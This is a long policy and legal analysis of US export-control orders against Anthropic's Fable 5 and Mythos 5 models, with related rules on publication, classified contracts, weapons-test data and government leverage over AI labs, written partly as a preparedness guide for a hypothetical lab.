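Officials say Anthropic refused to act. One told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get the company to pause the release (*Scoop*). David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model. Sacks also called the bypass serious enough to make a cyber weapon work, according to Rozenshtein (2026), *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

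Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, repeated the accusation in October. He said that Anthropic had refused to pull back a model after the government learned that the model's safeguards had failed, and that the company was under export controls within two hours (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael's department is Anthropic's opponent in court, so he is not a neutral witness.

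The accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both suggest that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model before they sent the letter, and they give similar estimates of how long the company had. Neither of Anthropic's public statements mentions the request, but Fortune, citing Politico, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei argued on calls with officials that the bypass was narrow. Anthropic probably did decline to withdraw the model at once, and the main dispute is whether that was reasonable.

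The public evidence on how serious the bypass was favours Anthropic, though much of it comes from the company itself. Anthropic says researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) agreed that the company's safeguards were extremely strong. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also signed a letter supporting Anthropic.

Commerce hasn't published a technical assessment to compare with Anthropic's. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When lawmakers asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said CAISI handles such assessments.

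Even if Anthropic is right that other models can do the same work, officials could still defend the order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, distinguishes controls on capabilities that an adversary can't get elsewhere from controls on any dangerous capability, however common. Anthropic's defence works only against the first kind. But under the second approach, the government would have had the same reason to restrict the other models, and it didn't restrict them.

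Concern about China may also have played a part. Semafor reported that officials worried about Mythos 5 reaching partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This would help explain why the order covered Mythos 5 at all, and why the model returned only for US institutions. But Hoefer notes that a related report, about a China-linked group gaining access to the model, rests on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue.

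### The legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two provisions, according to the Mayer Brown article on Mondaq:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

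Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has regularly used private letters to stop chip companies from supplying particular Chinese buyers. In April 2025 it used one to restrict Nvidia's sales of H20 chips to China, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge as a result, according to National Law Review. The Anthropic letter was much broader because it covered every foreign person in the world and a service used over the internet.

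#### Every country at once

An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never before used its power over emerging technology in this way. Section 744.22 is an older rule that concerns specific countries, but Lutnick used it to require licences for Canadians and Britons as well.

The government could reply that a foreign user anywhere might pass the model's help to Chinese intelligence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis, part of which Anthropic had supplied by publicising how dangerous Mythos was. But the same argument would justify worldwide controls on almost any useful technology, which would make the list of countries in section 744.22 pointless.

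Section 4817 doesn't have that limit, but its controls apply only to technologies that the government has identified as emerging or foundational through an interagency process with public notice. In a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two House members from each party asked whether he had followed that process. They wanted an answer by 26 June, but he doesn't seem to have replied publicly.

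Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and didn't need to, because is-informed letters don't require sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy Departments. That may be enough for a letter under section 744.22, but it doesn't explain how Commerce identified the two models as emerging technology. Each provision therefore seems to support only part of the order. Section 744.22 allows a sudden letter about certain countries, and the emerging-technology provision allows worldwide controls after a longer process.

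#### Is access an export?

Lawyers also doubt that using a model over the internet counts as receiving it, since BIS had advised for years that remote access to software generally isn't an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release, which would seem to apply to Fable 5 users, who never see the model's weights or code.

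Commerce could argue that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. Anthropic has accused Chinese labs of doing this. The essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code from a compiled program with enough effort, yet giving a compiled program to a foreign person in the United States isn't a deemed export. That comparison helps the case for access by foreign users in the United States, but it helps less for users abroad, because sending them a compiled program is an export.

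Mayer Brown also points out that under the EAR, technology is information needed for some other item, and that Lutnick didn't name one. Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they helped someone build hacking tools. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, including their help with recipes and tax returns.

The government's case is strongest for employees with access to the weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the model itself. Some lawyers also find the wider case convincing. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argues that the cautious response to a possible leak of cyber capabilities is to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. Her argument assumes that access is an export, which is disputed.

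### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a US company that used Fable 5 in its software for drafting and managing legal cases, sued the government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion employs developers who work remotely from Canada. It argued that no export classification covers cloud access to a model, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, and that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

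The company dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to the company's lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court has therefore decided whether the order was lawful. Anthropic doesn't seem to have challenged the order, although it was already suing the government over being designated a supply chain risk.

Another lab would find it hard to get a court ruling in time. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual statute on judicial review of agency action, so a challenger would probably have to show that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. An order that lasts less than three weeks can also end before a judge considers whether it was lawful. A lab that receives such a letter has to comply first, even if its lawyers think the government is wrong.

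### Other labs, and the missing rule

No other frontier lab is publicly known to have received a similar letter. This is only weak evidence that none has, because such letters are private and a lab might comply without announcing it. The House members asked Lutnick whether he had sent or planned to send any others. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities.

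OpenAI is not known to have received a letter, but on 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of partners that the government had approved, according to Semafor. The Mayer Brown article describes a developer, evidently OpenAI, that did this at the government's request and called it a "short-term step". A lab can therefore end up with a government-approved customer list even if it receives no order.

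When the controls ended, Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It promised to notify officials of serious bypasses and to provide staff and computing power for joint testing.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The proposal has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. An agreed scale wouldn't bind the Commerce Department, but it might have shortened the June dispute, because both sides would have been arguing about the same measurements.

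The government hasn't published a rule on access to models. National Law Review reported in July that nothing about the episode had appeared in the Federal Register. *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress that month that the restrictions were a step towards government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models. At the same hearing, he said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

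BIS's November rule covers access to chips rather than models, so as of December 2026 the regulations contain no test for when access to a lab's model needs a licence. Commerce could still send another letter, and officials have since described export controls as a way to discipline labs that don't cooperate.

### What a lab would need ready

Lab X could receive a similar letter on a Friday evening. Anthropic's experience suggests preparing five things:

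1. Nationality records. Lab X needs to know which users are US persons and which of them are in the United States, because the June order covered both foreign persons and foreign destinations. An internet address shows roughly where someone is but not their citizenship. Checking the papers of millions of consumers would be expensive and intrusive, but business customers could certify named users in advance. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises both developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality.
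2. Separable access. The lab should be able to switch off one model for one customer, or one person within a customer's account, without affecting anyone else. Anthropic could separate its models, which is why Opus 4.8 kept running. Lab X also needs the same switches at any cloud company that resells its models.
3. A staff plan. Foreign employees could lose access to the model that they are supposed to repair. Lab X's plan should name enough US persons, including permanent residents, to run the model, watch for misuse and fix its safeguards. Anthropic's public statement referred to "foreign nationals", and a lab that relied on that wording could wrongly lock out its green-card holders.
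4. A legal contact. An export lawyer and an executive who can withdraw a model should both be reachable at any hour, along with an engineer who can reproduce a reported bypass. They should know whom to call at BIS and CAISI, and should ask officials to put the evidence and the exact scope of the order in writing.
5. A route to a partial licence. Lutnick set out an application procedure in the first letter, but an ordinary licence can take three months. Anthropic got its first relief through an approved list instead. Lab X could keep a similar list of hospitals, utilities and security firms that most need the model, with details of their owners and foreign staff.

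Only the first two could have avoided a complete shutdown, and only if Anthropic had prepared both. It could then have kept Mythos 5 running for any partner whose users were all US persons in the United States, which seems feasible for a small group of known organisations. Some business customers could also have kept Fable 5. For example, Legion's American staff might have continued to use it while its Canadian developers lost access.

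Nothing on the list would have kept Fable 5 available to the general public. To do that, Anthropic would have had to verify every consumer's nationality and location before the letter arrived, and few companies would collect that much personal data in case of an order that might never come. A careful lab with good records might still turn everything off for the first night, because it could be liable for a single user who had lied about their citizenship.

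The staff plan and the list of priority customers would have shortened the disruption but not prevented it. A good legal contact might have prevented the letter, but perhaps not the loss of service. If officials' account is right, Anthropic could have avoided the order by withdrawing Fable 5 when they asked. Its customers would still have lost the model that evening, but Anthropic could have decided when to restore it, and its foreign employees could have kept working on the repair.

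## Deciding what may still be published or released

The June order could apply to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly because Anthropic had kept their weights private. The EAR generally don't cover published software or technology, so a lab that posts its weights online doesn't need a licence for each foreigner who downloads them. But contracts, the ITAR and secrecy agreements can still forbid publication, and a lab can't recall a paper or a set of weights once other people have copies.

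### Published information

Section 734.7 of the EAR covers unclassified technology and software that a company has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. A company can meet this standard by posting the material on an open website or by presenting it at a conference in any country that interested members of the public can attend.

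The exclusion also lets a lab send an unpublished manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, journal reviewers or conference organisers if the lab intends to make the material public once it is accepted.

The condition about further dissemination could affect some open-weight releases. Weights probably still count as published if the licence limits how people use the model but lets anyone download it and pass it on. They probably don't if the lab approves each applicant or forbids them to share copies. As long as general-purpose weights are EAR99, whether they count as published matters mainly for embargoed countries and sanctioned companies.

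Even technology on the Commerce Control List can stop being subject to export controls once it is published. A lab could publish its own advanced chip design without a licence, although it would need one to email the design to an engineer in China before publication. BIS still controls some published encryption software and published files that let a machine produce gun parts.

Export controls exclude published information, but Americans still may not knowingly help a foreign weapons programme, even by explaining published papers.

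#### The narrower ITAR exclusion

The ITAR term for published information is "public domain". The definition, reprinted in Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, lists specific channels, such as bookshops, libraries, patents and open conferences in the United States, so a talk in Vienna doesn't qualify. Other forms of public release, such as posting on a website, require approval from the responsible government agency.

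The State Department has long maintained that companies need approval before they put technical data into the public domain by any channel. A lab therefore can't remove a missile design from ITAR control by posting it online, and posting it without approval would probably be a violation.

### When a company's research is fundamental research

The exclusion for published information mostly helps a lab that has finished its work. Section 734.8 covers "fundamental research", and helps while the work is still going on. Researchers can discuss unpublished results with foreign colleagues if three conditions hold:

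- The research is in science, engineering or mathematics, and researchers in the field ordinarily publish such results and share them widely.
- The researchers haven't accepted restrictions on the results for proprietary or national security reasons.
- They intend to publish the results.

Both companies and universities can qualify. The EAR had a separate paragraph for corporate research, still present in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), until a 2016 revision put everyone under the same test.

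Frontier labs may have trouble meeting the third condition because they keep many results secret. The EAR cover a result once a lab decides to keep it proprietary, even if the project began as open research. Lab X could record at the start of each project what it plans to publish, and move anything it later decides to withhold into its ordinary classification process.

The exclusion doesn't cover controlled material that researchers receive to do the work. The University of Hawaii warns that foreign researchers may be free to see a project's results while the sponsor's data remains restricted to US persons.

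#### Losing the protection through a contract

A lab can lose the fundamental research exclusion by signing a contract that lets a sponsor block publication, even if the sponsor never does. If a drug company pays Lab X to study toxins and can veto publication, for example, Lab X might need a licence to share the results with some of its own foreign staff. Losing the exclusion matters much less for ordinary training methods, because they are usually EAR99.

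A sponsor's review doesn't forfeit the exclusion if the sponsor is only checking a paper for its own confidential information or asking for a temporary delay to protect a patent. But the sponsor can't have a general right to approve publication. Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory, also tells its researchers that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship limits on who can join the team.

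A lab doesn't lose the exclusion just because the government funds its research or its contract includes a reminder to obey export law. If the government can withhold permission to publish, the lab loses the exclusion until it satisfies the restriction or the government lifts it. Research that a lab voluntarily submits for government review still qualifies if the lab releases it in line with that review.

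The ITAR's fundamental research exclusion covers only research at accredited US universities and colleges. The State Department proposed new definitions in *International Traffic in Arms* (2015), but the text that Stony Brook reprints keeps this limit. A frontier lab can't rely on the exclusion for its own employees' research, even if they publish all of it.

### What a classified contract adds

Each classified contract comes with a security classification specification, DD Form 254. Its public release section bars the lab from publishing any information about the contract, classified or not, without government approval. The NISPOM rule contains the same restriction.

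To get approval, the lab sends the material to the office named on the form, with the date and place of the planned release. It doesn't need approval to announce that it has won the contract, to describe the subject in general terms if the subject isn't classified, or to repeat information that the government has already cleared. Declassified information still needs approval, because declassifying a document doesn't authorise its release.

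Some unclassified defence contracts restrict publication too. Clause 252.204-7000 of the Pentagon's procurement rules bars contractors from releasing unclassified information about the contract without written approval, unless the information was already public or the contracting officer has agreed in writing that the project is fundamental research. A lab that wants to publish should ask for that agreement before signing the contract. Prototype agreements outside the ordinary procurement rules can set different terms, so the lab has to read each one.

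#### Duties that last for life

The non-disclosure agreement that every cleared employee signs, Standard Form 312, never expires. It forbids disclosing classified information and requires an employee who is unsure whether something is classified to ask before disclosing it. It doesn't require the employee to submit everything they write for review.

Employees with access to sensitive compartmented information accept a stricter duty. They must submit any writing, including fiction, that contains or might derive from this information for government review before showing it to anyone not authorised to see it. The government promises to respond within 30 working days. The duty still applies after a researcher moves to another lab, and her uncleared co-authors may also have to wait for the review.

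The Supreme Court upheld a similar agreement in Snepp v. United States (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information, but the court still let it take his profits.

#### The work that stays free

A facility clearance doesn't give the government the right to review everything a lab publishes. Lab X can still publish research done with its own money and data, describe its commercial models and release unclassified safety tests. Uncleared staff who don't work on the classified contract can write papers as before.

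Ideas that move between classified and commercial work are harder to handle. If a cleared engineer sees a model fail on a classified network and suggests a general fix, a paper about the fix might reveal the failure. If uncleared researchers had already found the same problem in the commercial product, Lab X could publish their work, but it should have dated records showing that they found it independently. If the idea came from the classified project, the lab should ask the agency before publishing, even if the paper never mentions a government customer.

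### The encryption cases

In the 1990s, the government tried to use export law to control the publication of encryption software. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle. The State Department told him he needed a licence for his source code, his plain-English instructions and his academic paper. He sued in 1995, and the department then accepted that he could publish the paper without a licence. A district judge struck down the ITAR controls in 1996 and, a year later, the EAR controls that had replaced them.

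In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three Ninth Circuit judges agreed with the district judge that cryptographers' source code was protected speech. They reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas precisely, as mathematicians use equations. The government argued that code also operates a computer, but the majority held that this function didn't remove the protection.

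The licensing system was therefore a prior restraint, meaning a rule that stops speech before it happens, and it lacked the necessary safeguards. Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They had to decide on an application or refer it to the President within 90 days, but the President had no deadline, and an applicant who was refused couldn't go to court.

The majority stressed that its ruling was narrow. It didn't hold that all software is speech, and it gave no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form that a computer runs. It also left open the possibility of restraining publication that would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation, but the government hadn't claimed such damage. The dissenting judge saw encryption code mainly as a tool, reasoning that most people who download it want to use it and aren't interested in the ideas it expresses.

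#### How the case ended

Bernstein's victory didn't become binding precedent because the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the ruling, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government loosened its rules for open-source encryption in January 2000, before the rehearing, and the case went back to the district court. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome, but the judge dismissed his case in 2003 for lack of standing, because he couldn't show the rules were likely to harm him.

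A law blog post, *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003), accused the government of improving its rules whenever a court looked likely to strike them down. Bernstein had effectively won the freedom to publish, but it took eight years of litigation and produced no ruling that would protect anyone else.

A second case, the Sixth Circuit's *Junger v. Daley* (2000), did leave a precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor, could export a printed book chapter containing encryption code but needed a licence to export the electronic version. The court held that source code is protected speech but that courts should also consider what the code does. It applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a restriction can survive if it serves an important government interest and doesn't burden speech much more than necessary.

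Public encryption source code is now easy to release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* requires an email notification, after which the EAR no longer cover the code. The Linux Foundation's *Non-Standard Cryptography* says only code using non-standard encryption needs the email, which probably reflects a later change to the rules.

### Would weights get the same protection?

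The government would probably lose in court if it required a licence for every paper about AI training. Such papers express scientific ideas in ordinary language and equations, and the Bernstein majority treated restrictions on them as the clearest kind of censorship. The government would have a better chance with a narrow restriction on model weights.

Snuffle's source code filled fewer than four printed pages, and a trained programmer could read it. A frontier model's weights may contain hundreds of billions of numbers that no one can read as an argument, so they look more like object code, which the Ninth Circuit did not rule on. Most people who download weights want to run the model, so weights also fit the dissenting judge's description of a tool.

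A lab could answer that the Bernstein court looked at how people in the field used code, and that AI researchers use weights to test each other's claims and study how models work. A paper alone doesn't let them do this. The argument is serious when applied to small research models but weaker for a product with millions of users, although being useful doesn't stop something from being speech.

Courts can also restrict code even when they treat it as protected speech. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A similar restriction on weights with dangerous hacking abilities could survive a First Amendment challenge, particularly if it had clear criteria and short deadlines.

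The current licensing system would be easier to challenge in court than a carefully designed one. If a judge accepted that publishing weights is expression, the system would face the same objections as in the 1990s, because BIS has broad discretion, the President has no deadline for decisions, and judicial review is limited.

BIS would first have to amend section 734.7, its exclusion for published information, which had no exception for model weights as of August 2026. The rule on gun files is a possible model, since it keeps files that are ready for a machine to use under the EAR even after someone has posted them online.

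Any such rule would have to apply before publication, because anyone can download weights once they are public. BIS used similar reasoning when it lifted controls on more public encryption software in 2011, saying that anyone could already download it without restriction, as quoted by the compliance firm Visual Compliance. A lab that disagreed with a restriction would have to decide whether to obey it for years while the courts considered the question.

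### The biosecurity argument

Labs test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and many of the best testers are foreign. In *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) argue that export rules can make this safety work illegal without a licence. A model's answer about producing ricin may be technology controlled under the EAR, and one about turning anthrax into a weapon may be technical data controlled under ITAR. Showing either to a British tester in San Francisco can be a deemed export. The testers' own prompts and reports can also contain controlled information.

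According to the paper, an initial licence can take a month or more, while competition pushes labs to finish their tests within weeks. A lab might then use only American testers, test less, or break the law. The paper also raises a concern about a rule that bars Americans from assisting foreign biological weapons programmes. It argues that the rule shouldn't apply to honest safety tests, but asks BIS to confirm this so that researchers don't fear prosecution.

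The problem is smaller under the EAR than it first appears. According to the paper itself, many biological technologies need no licence for members of the Australia Group, 43 countries that cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. Many of the British, Canadian and European experts in the paper's examples would therefore be covered. A separate exception allows some sharing with allied governments for biodefence.

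The ITAR are much more restrictive, because their exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents. Both agencies can issue licences that last several years, so a lab that knows who its testers will be could apply well before the next model is ready. That wouldn't help if it needed a specialist at short notice.

The evidence that labs have cut back their testing is thin. The authors don't describe a test that a lab cancelled or weakened because of export rules. Their best evidence is OpenAI's October 2025 request to the White House for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also accept that export rules give labs a reason to test, since a developer could be liable if its public model reveals controlled information.

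One proposal would start with clear guidance, then add narrow exceptions for approved organisations. Participants would come from low-risk countries, and the organisations would have to screen staff, keep records and accept audits. This seems a reasonable trade, because officials would learn more about who handles the information than if labs avoided the subject.

### Checks before a release

A lab could ask the same five questions about a paper, a talk, a set of weights or a file for a partner:

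1. Did any contract pay for the work, supply data for it or restrict its publication?
2. Has any author had access to classified information on a related subject?
3. Does the material contain anything that the ITAR or nuclear rules might cover?
4. Will everyone be able to get it and pass it on?
5. Who will receive it before publication, or receive more than the public does?

If the answer to any of the first three questions is yes, someone outside the research team should review the release. The table shows how the last two questions apply to different releases, assuming no contract or secrecy agreement prohibits them.

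| Release | Under the EAR | If it contains ITAR data | Easy mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Free, including drafts sent to foreign reviewers | Needs government approval first | Sending reviewers extra code that the lab won't publish |
| Weights | Free if anyone can download and share them | Needs government approval first | Calling a release open when the lab approves each user |
| Conference talk | Free in any country if the event is open | Needs approval, and an event abroad doesn't qualify as public domain | Revealing unpublished details in answers to questions |
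| Results for one foreign institute | Depends on the content, country and recipient, unless it is fundamental research | Needs a licence or an exemption | Treating a private exchange as publication |

Universities' advice about foreign partners is sometimes stricter than section 734.8. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* says that the fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover research outside the United States. Section 734.8 has no such limit, so the advice probably reflects the ITAR. The university also warns against relying on the exclusion for work with sanctioned or prohibited parties, which is sensible advice for a lab too.

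### Three decisions at Lab X

#### A paper on a training method

Lab X's researchers have found a cheaper way to train models. They used the lab's own money and data, and none of the authors has worked on a classified project. The method is EAR99 and the lab intends to publish it, so the authors can send drafts to reviewers in Beijing or Boston if the reviewers don't work for a sanctioned organisation.

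Lab X decides to leave out the code that makes the method work at full scale. This doesn't affect the paper, but the EAR still cover the code. One author plans to explain the code privately to a professor after a conference. She should first check who employs him, because he could work for a Chinese university on the Entity List. Lab X will find it harder to decide whether it wants competitors to have its method than whether it can legally share it.

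If a cleared author got the idea from an intelligence project, the lab should hold the draft and send it for review, even if her name is removed from the paper.

#### An open-weight release

Before Lab X releases a medium-sized model for anyone to download, it should confirm that the model contains no military customer's data and nothing merged from a version trained under a government contract. It should then test for dangerous abilities, since users can remove safeguards from weights they control.

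If the model passes, Lab X can publish it without an export licence. The model's licence should let users share copies, or the lab can't safely treat the weights as published. The weights remain under the EAR until the release, so the lab should check the location and owners of any company that will host them before then.

If testing finds that a model has unusually strong hacking abilities, Lab X should talk to officials before deciding whether to publish the weights. Current law probably doesn't require their permission, but Commerce could send an is-informed letter while the weights are still private. It would be reckless to post the weights after receiving such a letter and rely on the exclusion for published software. The lab could release a less capable model while it argues its case.

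#### A weapons test result for a British partner

Lab X's tests suggest that a new model gives useful help with producing ricin and weaponizing anthrax. The lab wants a British testing company to check the results. It can't call the test transcripts fundamental research, because it doesn't intend to publish them.

The lab can probably send a short summary immediately, giving the model's scores and a general description of the tasks, as long as the summary contains no technical instructions. A US person who knows the rules should read it first.

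The parts of the ricin transcripts that restate published science can be released freely. The rest may be technology controlled under the EAR, but Lab X can probably send it to Britain without a licence if the Australia Group provision covers its entry on the control list. Lab X should also ask about the nationality of the British company's staff, because showing the transcripts to an Iranian employee in London could count as a re-export to Iran.

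Lab X should hold back the anthrax transcripts until the State Department authorises the transfer. It can ask for a licence that also covers later tests by the same named people, to avoid the same delay with its next model. In the meantime, American testers can check the results, and the lab can report an urgent danger to a US agency, since giving information to US officials in the United States isn't an export.

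## What control over itself a lab gives up

A lab with a facility clearance still belongs to its shareholders, and the government doesn't get a seat on its board. The lab gives up narrower freedoms, such as appointing a chief executive whom the government refuses to clear, or selling a foreign fund a veto over its budget. The government can also put pressure on a lab that disagrees with it, and its strongest ways of doing so also work on labs without a clearance.

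The table covers six decisions a lab makes about itself. The last column applies if the lab puts its classified work in a cleared subsidiary and DCSA agrees to exclude the parent.

| Decision | Main rules | How tightly they bind | Would a cleared subsidiary avoid them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing investors | FOCI rules and CFIUS | Loosely for passive stakes, tightly for foreign vetoes and board seats | Partly, because DCSA still examines the parent's owners |
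| Appointing directors and executives | NISPOM rule | Tightly for the senior management official, loosely for most directors | Mostly |
| Hiring | Clearance and export rules | Loosely for ordinary research, tightly for classified and ITAR work | Yes for clearances, no for export rules |
| Placing offices and computing abroad | EAR and ITAR | Loosely at present | No |
| Setting terms of use | Contracts, NSPM-11 and procurement law | Tightly for defence customers | Hardly at all |
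| Leaving defence work | Contracts and NSPM-11 | Loosely in law, but leaving can take months | Partly, because the lab could close or sell it |

### Investors and leaders

A cleared lab can sell shares to almost anyone, but it will probably need a mitigation measure if a foreign investor wants real power over the company. This can cost the lab money, because investors may pay more for shares that come with a board seat and a veto. Having a subsidiary hold the clearance only partly solves the problem, because CFIUS can still review a foreign investment in the parent.

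FOCI rules don't limit American investors, however much influence they have, or the US government as a shareholder. The government took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in 2025, and officials have since favoured buying stakes in AI companies, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI.

A cleared lab loses the most freedom over its leadership in choosing a chief executive. If the chief executive is the senior management official, DCSA must clear them, which in effect gives the government a veto over the board's choice. A cleared subsidiary helps most with this problem, because Lab X could keep a chief executive who refuses vetting if DCSA agreed to exclude the parent. A lab with a foreign majority owner gives up more control, because DCSA must also approve its outside directors or proxy holders.

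The rules allow one person to control a cleared company. SpaceX almost certainly has a clearance, and according to its *S-1/A*, a filing for its stock market listing, Elon Musk will be able to choose its board for as long as he holds a majority of the votes.

### Staff, offices and data centres

Classified jobs are almost entirely closed to non-citizens. If Lab X puts those jobs in a subsidiary, hiring at the parent barely changes, but the deemed-export rules apply just as they would without the subsidiary.

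The government also decides which foreign researchers can work in the United States. Anthropic's stock market prospectus warns that hostility to the company's public positions could lead to visa decisions affecting its staff, investigations, selective enforcement and unfavourable treatment in government purchasing. Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek news report, cites Politico for this list. At Lab X, 250 of the 1,000 technical staff would be exposed to visa decisions.

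Lab X can open an office in London or rent servers in Norway without DCSA's permission, although a cleared lab must report its foreign subsidiaries and contracts. The main limit on where the lab can run its computing is BIS's November rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies, and BIS could add another limit with little warning. According to *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus also mentions that Washington might restrict sales to customers linked to China or limit where the company deploys its models.

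Classified and ITAR work must stay on approved systems, but this usually affects only the government's copy of a model. In December, for example, Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted US public-sector security teams through AWS GovCloud, a separate part of Amazon's cloud for sensitive government work. GovCloud is the first region where approved customers can use Mythos on ITAR material, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). A lab can therefore meet these requirements through a cloud supplier and keep its commercial servers elsewhere.

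### Terms of use under NSPM-11

The NISPOM rule doesn't cover what customers may do with a lab's model. A lab can forbid any use it chooses, and a government customer can refuse to buy. In June 2026 the White House strengthened the government's bargaining position with NSPM-11, which also offers labs help with vetting.

Under section 2(c), national security agencies must use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval.

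Section 3(b) requires officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year if national security requires them, and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days.

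It is unclear how far section 2(c) restricts terms of use. If the Pentagon promises in a contract not to use a model for domestic surveillance, the lab gains no power to switch anything off, so the promise seems compatible with the memorandum. A filter that blocks certain requests is harder to judge, because the wording doesn't make clear whether the government's approval excuses only modifications or also such filters. If it excuses both, a lab could keep any filter that officials had accepted in advance.

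OpenAI claims to keep "full discretion" over its safety stack (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI sweeps in to ink deal with Pentagon*). But if it updated a classifier and the classifier then refused more military requests, officials could call that degrading the system. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon predates the memorandum, and the company doesn't seem to have disclosed whether the agreement has changed since.

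The memorandum doesn't define a "pattern of conduct" or give companies a way to dispute the finding. Agencies can already end government contracts for their own convenience if they pay for work done, so section 3(b) mainly instructs them to do something they could already choose to do. The section also mentions termination for default, which is more serious because it can make a company liable for the cost of a replacement and harm its later bids. To terminate for default, an agency would need to show that the company had breached its contract, and departing from White House policy isn't automatically a breach.

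In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, argues that the memo settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what it may lawfully do, and he wants Congress to set those limits. In the same piece, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks how the country benefits if the dispute deprives it of a leading lab's technology.

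A lab can still keep some limits on how the military uses its models if the Pentagon accepts them. OpenAI says its defence contracts bar using its models for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or making high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But OpenAI also agreed that the Pentagon could use its models for "any lawful purpose", and Kahn found it unclear how both could be true. If the limits only restate current law, they would weaken whenever the law did.

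### The designation of Anthropic

Anthropic asked for two exceptions to the Pentagon's use of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance of Americans, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. After the talks failed, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February 2026 that the company was a supply chain risk, and made the formal determination on 3 March. According to Kahn, this was the first time the government had used the label against an American company.

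Hegseth also declared that no military contractor could do "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. That would have been far more damaging than losing Pentagon sales, because Amazon, Google and Nvidia all have investments in Anthropic and work with the military. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the ban "attempted corporate murder". Peter Harrell, a former National Security Council official, said the designation could cover only work on Pentagon contracts.

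Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. In August the federal district court in San Francisco held that his use of the Pentagon's own procurement statute was unlawful and was retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. The court permanently blocked that designation.

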